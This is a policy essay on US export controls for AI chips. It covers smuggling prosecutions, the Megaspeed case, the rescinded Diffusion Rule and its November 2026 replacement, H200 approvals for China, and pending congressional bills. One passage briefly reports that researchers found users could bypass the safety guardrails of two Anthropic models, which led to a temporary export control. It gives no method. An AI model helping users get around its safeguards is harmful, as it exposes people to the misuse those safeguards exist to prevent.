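In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports that were under way while Anthropic was drafting its letter. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips.

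The investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against two other men, which were unproven as of the department's announcement in December 2025. Prosecutors say conspirators bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in countries where no license was needed. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

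In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder denies the charges. The plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but the $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure.

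The same month, federal authorities arrested the head of a California technology company on charges of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Uko (2026) in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The executive has not been convicted. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar features across five prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods.

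Prosecutions cover only the people who get caught. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support firm conclusions about any one year. As a rough comparison, the three American cases above involve about $2.96 billion, most of it alleged. That would buy at most 118,000 H100s, and fewer in practice because some of the money went to other server parts. If prosecutors have found only part of the trade, a total in the low hundreds of thousands over several years is plausible.

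Anthropic was therefore right that smuggling was large-scale and organized, even though it had picked poor examples. The Diffusion Rule would have helped more on some smuggling routes than on others. Malaysia and Singapore were in Tier 2, so moving $300 million worth of chips through them in a year would have required a license, a vetted buyer or at least eight buyers with no visible common owner. But the rule did not require a license for sales within the United States, so a smuggler who claimed to have an American customer could have avoided it. Smugglers who put false labels on servers would presumably also have signed false certificates. The cases support Anthropic's request for more enforcement money better than its request for a lower threshold.

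Chinese-owned firms may not need to smuggle chips to get them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners. Some of these companies leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A lease can let a foreign customer use a chip without anyone shipping it abroad.

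### What officials have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted AI chips to China, and American and Singaporean officers inspected it in person in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

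On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Megaspeed now needs a license for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will deny applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

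Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. It had earlier investigated the company's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show whether chips are missing, but not, by itself, who has been using the rest. The suspicion is serious, but for now the case should not be counted as proven smuggling.

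### Would other countries have turned to Huawei?

Nvidia's more substantial objection was about losing markets. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the industry was already being pushed out of China and that the rule would force it to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world." He said Huawei was stepping in and building data centers in third countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association also said the rule would hurt American chipmakers.

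"Retreat" was an exaggeration, because the rule set no limit on sales to Tier 1, and vetted companies could have bought far more than the Tier 2 country caps allowed.

Huawei also had few chips to offer. If it exported all of the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, it could supply about 18 countries with 50,000 each, the size of a Tier 2 cap, and would have none left for China. Huawei is far behind in output, at least, although Huang said in Washington that China was "not behind" and called Huawei "incredible in computing and network technology," according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025).

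The objection is stronger over ten years than over two. A government with reason to think Washington may cut off its supply will want a second supplier, even a worse one, and its engineers will learn that supplier's software. The caps could also cause resentment before they took effect. An official from a Tier 2 country told Combs that the White House had "no idea" the country was one of the largest data center hubs.

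### Could anyone have run it?

CSIS called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that would determine who could buy chips, where buyers put them, and how they secured them. Officials would have had to track country caps, company allowances, the share of cloud companies' chips in each country, and the ultimate owners of thousands of buyers. Anthropic partly acknowledged this burden when it asked for a bigger budget for BIS.

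Some supporters of controls wanted the rule changed too. The *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes control of compute as the most promising way to steer AI toward allies and away from adversaries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, proposed changes to the compute allocations and the definition of controlled models. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* also urges BIS to account for algorithmic progress and for uses of compute other than initial training. Both make a fixed limit like the rule's 10^26 operations less effective. As methods improve, more capable models can be trained within the limit, and a limit on training does not restrict how many copies of a finished model someone can run.

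### The danger of a race

In its comment, MIRI also raises the possibility of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, which Anthropic does not. Anthropic believes the first nation to build powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage. A government that agrees has a reason to cut safety testing short and little reason to join a pause that a rival might break. If Beijing agrees too, each side has a reason to hurry because the other is hurrying. In its section on risks, Anthropic discussed what adversaries might do with AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not the danger that developers fail to control their own AI systems, which a race would make worse.

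Defenders of controls can answer that a large lead gives a country time to delay a model for more testing. Keeping large clusters in a few countries would also make a pause easier to verify, because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The second argument seems stronger. Public American models led by about three months in late 2026, which leaves little time for delay, and a lead makes AI safer only if the leader slows down, which Anthropic did not propose.

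### Who stood to gain

Nvidia's accusation that Anthropic wanted to "manipulate regulators" has some basis, because Anthropic stood to benefit from the rule. Chips that Nvidia could not ship to Malaysia would have been available to American buyers, including Anthropic. This could have lowered the price of Anthropic's most important input. The rule would also have hindered competitors like DeepSeek by making smuggling harder.

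Nvidia's interest in the rule was at least as direct. Fortune reported in January 2025 that the company earned more abroad than at home and got 17% of its revenue from China. While chips were scarce, Nvidia could have sold American customers many of the chips that the caps kept from foreign buyers, so the rule threatened its future growth more than its immediate sales.

These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Some of Anthropic's interests also weighed against the rule. Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, runs a cloud business whose foreign expansion the rule would have limited. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the company's behalf. Anthropic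 lost customers as a result, though the ban also kept its models away from Chinese competitors.

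## What did the government do with the rule and with Anthropic's proposals?

The Trump administration rejected Anthropic's main request on May 13, 2025, two weeks after Anthropic made it. The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came in November 2026, and by then the department had approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for sale to China. The new rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule does some of what Anthropic wanted, mainly by restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries.

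### Eighteen months without enforcement

The Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The research firm Kharon reports that the department also objected to downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status," which it saw as bad for diplomacy.

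On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, including one for industry on preventing chip diversion, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Guidance explains how officials read existing law. These documents did not extend the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore or the other Tier 2 countries that had been free of it, so exporters could keep shipping chips there without applying for a license.

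National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that dropping the rule also appeared to reopen a loophole in the controls on rented chips. BIS had planned to presume that a cloud company training a very large model for a Chinese customer would end up exporting the model's weights, an export that would have needed a license.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after its repeal was announced, but officials did not enforce it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to overturn it by a special procedure. Commerce argued that it had only begun repealing the rule and had nothing to send. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, partly disagreed. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*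 (2026), GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted.

GAO's decision had little practical effect because a resolution overturning the policy would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But GAO confirmed that the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, was still legally in force.

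Commerce sent a replacement for the rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Reuters reported that under a draft, a foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. Anthropic had also wanted agreements with host governments before exports of 50,000 chips or more, but only for countries at high risk of smuggling.

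### Chips for China

While the replacement stalled, the administration loosened the controls on China, which the Diffusion Rule had not changed. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had restricted in April, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The H200 matches the H100's processing performance and has more and faster memory.

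BIS wrote this decision into its regulations on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had refused such licenses by default. Under the Federal Register notice (2026), they must judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 where the worldwide license requirement would have started.

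The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so Nvidia could send China at most one H200 for every two it delivered at home. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch.

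BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese firm could get H200s more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. On May 31, 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that advanced chips for these operations have required a license since November 2023. But a Chinese firm could rent someone else's chips in Singapore without a license.

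Officials approved far more chips than companies delivered. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records a House committee chair released in November, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. As of May, suppliers had delivered none of the approved chips, so any that China received legally must have shipped after May. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

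The approvals still show how far policy had moved. The Diffusion Rule would have capped a Tier 2 country such as Poland at 50,000 H100s over three years. If the chips approved for China averaged an H100's performance, they came to nearly 18 times that cap, and about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Delivering them would have shrunk the American lead more than most of the smuggling that Anthropic described.

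### The November 2026 rule

BIS published an interim final rule on November 19, 2026. It took effect immediately, with 60 days for public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights.

A scandal strongly influenced the rule's timing. US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Huang admitted to an affair with her. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. There is no evidence that Anthropic's letter, by then 18 months old, influenced the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction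 of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented.

The first main change concerns rented chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has now narrowed that position by regulating the chips that go into the data center. An exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other Tier 3 countries. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts serving such customers above the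 limit.

Data centers that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media. It also made claims about whether past rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

At about 15,830 TPP per chip, 12 million TPP is roughly 760 H100s, or about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The Diffusion Rule's threshold was 1,700 H100s, but the new limit is not a reduction of it, because the two measure different things. The old limit counted the chips one owner received in a calendar year, while the new one measures how much computing power a data center, or a group of linked data centers, makes available to Chinese customers, and it does not reset. A Malaysian company could own 10,000 H100s without reaching the new limit if it rented none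 of them to Chinese firms.

The limit is too low for training a leading model in one place. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16, the bit length of the numbers commonly used in training, gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If a company used 40% of that, a training run the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would take two and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers throughout might halve the time, but that would still be too slow. The Diffusion Rule's much higher limit on remote training would have allowed such a run.

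The new limit does less to stop Chinese companies from running finished models abroad. Answering users' questions does not require all the chips to be in one place, so a company could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centers. An exporter's obligation also depends on what it knows about a data center's customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS requires "robust due diligence" on who owns those customers. However, smugglers have already shown they can hide ownership.

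The second main change requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Including Malaysia and Singapore is consistent with the smuggling cases, several of which involve them. The rules for the rest of Tier 2 mostly went back to what they were before January 2025.

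### Tier 2, the threshold and enforcement

Anthropic had suggested promoting trusted countries to Tier 1, but this was no longer possible once the tiers were gone. The government made deals with individual countries instead. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to protect US technology from diversion, according to the White House. Anthropic had wanted much the same promises from countries at high risk of smuggling.

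In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By CSIS's conversion, each allowance equaled about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole Tier 2 country, although a vetted company could have received a similar number under the rule.

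The US government thus adopted the idea of trading chips for security promises, but set no general rule for when a country has to make them. The five countries in the November rule face a license requirement instead. Stan reports that BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further license rules. American companies' own data centers in the five countries are exempt, but Anthropic's proposed condition would have applied to the largest of them.

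The government never lowered or enforced the no-license threshold, and then abolished the system of caps to which the threshold was an exception. In the five listed countries, the result may still be stricter than what Anthropic requested, because the exclusion that Morrison Foerster describes covers companies with American headquarters but not small foreign buyers. In India or Poland, a buyer with no Chinese ties can again import any number of chips without a license.

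Anthropic's request for more enforcement funding fared better. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of roughly 23%. Anthropic had named no figure, so it is impossible to say whether this met its request. Many others in Washington had also asked for a larger budget, so the increase does not show that Anthropic persuaded anyone.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

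Anthropic had asked for "appropriate" restrictions on exporting model weights but had not specified them. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. It used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company, without public rulemaking, that a specific item now needs a license. The government had used the same method to restrict Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

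Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

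The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was still in the regulations at the time. BIS had designed it to stop adversaries from obtaining the weights. In June the government was responding to a different danger, that customers would misuse a model whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's request was too vague to show whether the company would have considered the June response an "appropriate" restriction.

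In November BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights from its regulations. No standing license requirement now applies specifically to the weights of advanced models, though BIS can still send another letter. Developers have less to comply with day to day, but it is harder for them to predict when the government will intervene.

### Anthropic's later position and the three bills

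Anthropic continued to argue for tight chip controls after the rule's collapse. Tarun Chhabra made the company's case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, shortly before the administration agreed to H200 chip sales to China. At Davos the next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May 2026 the company, which had told Commerce to expect powerful AI before 2028, published a paper on competition between the United States and China up to that year.

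In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade group, over three export control bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Quitting a trade group means losing allies on other issues, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to export controls than another policy paper. The bills also serve Anthropic's interests, since they would make it harder for Chinese competitors to get chips.

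The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The immediate effect would be modest. Blackwell chips such as the B200 score about 36,000 TPP, well above the January rule's ceiling of 21,000, so BIS already refuses them by default. But a president can change BIS's policy without Congress, as Trump did for the H200, but could not lift a statutory ban that way. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, which falls below the Blackwell class.

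The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. One option is to check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away.

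This check could catch smugglers who relabel servers and falsify shipping papers, because it doesn't rely on paperwork. It would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose "periodic" inspections instead, which might give a data center time to move evidence. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the concern is reasonable because inspections work better when the operator cannot predict them.

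The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Of the three bills, it would most directly affect how many chips China can make for itself.

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers moved to add the other two, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the negotiators needed.

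Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, which gives the three measures a good chance of becoming law. As of December 5, 2026, negotiators were still preparing to release the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before Trump could sign it.
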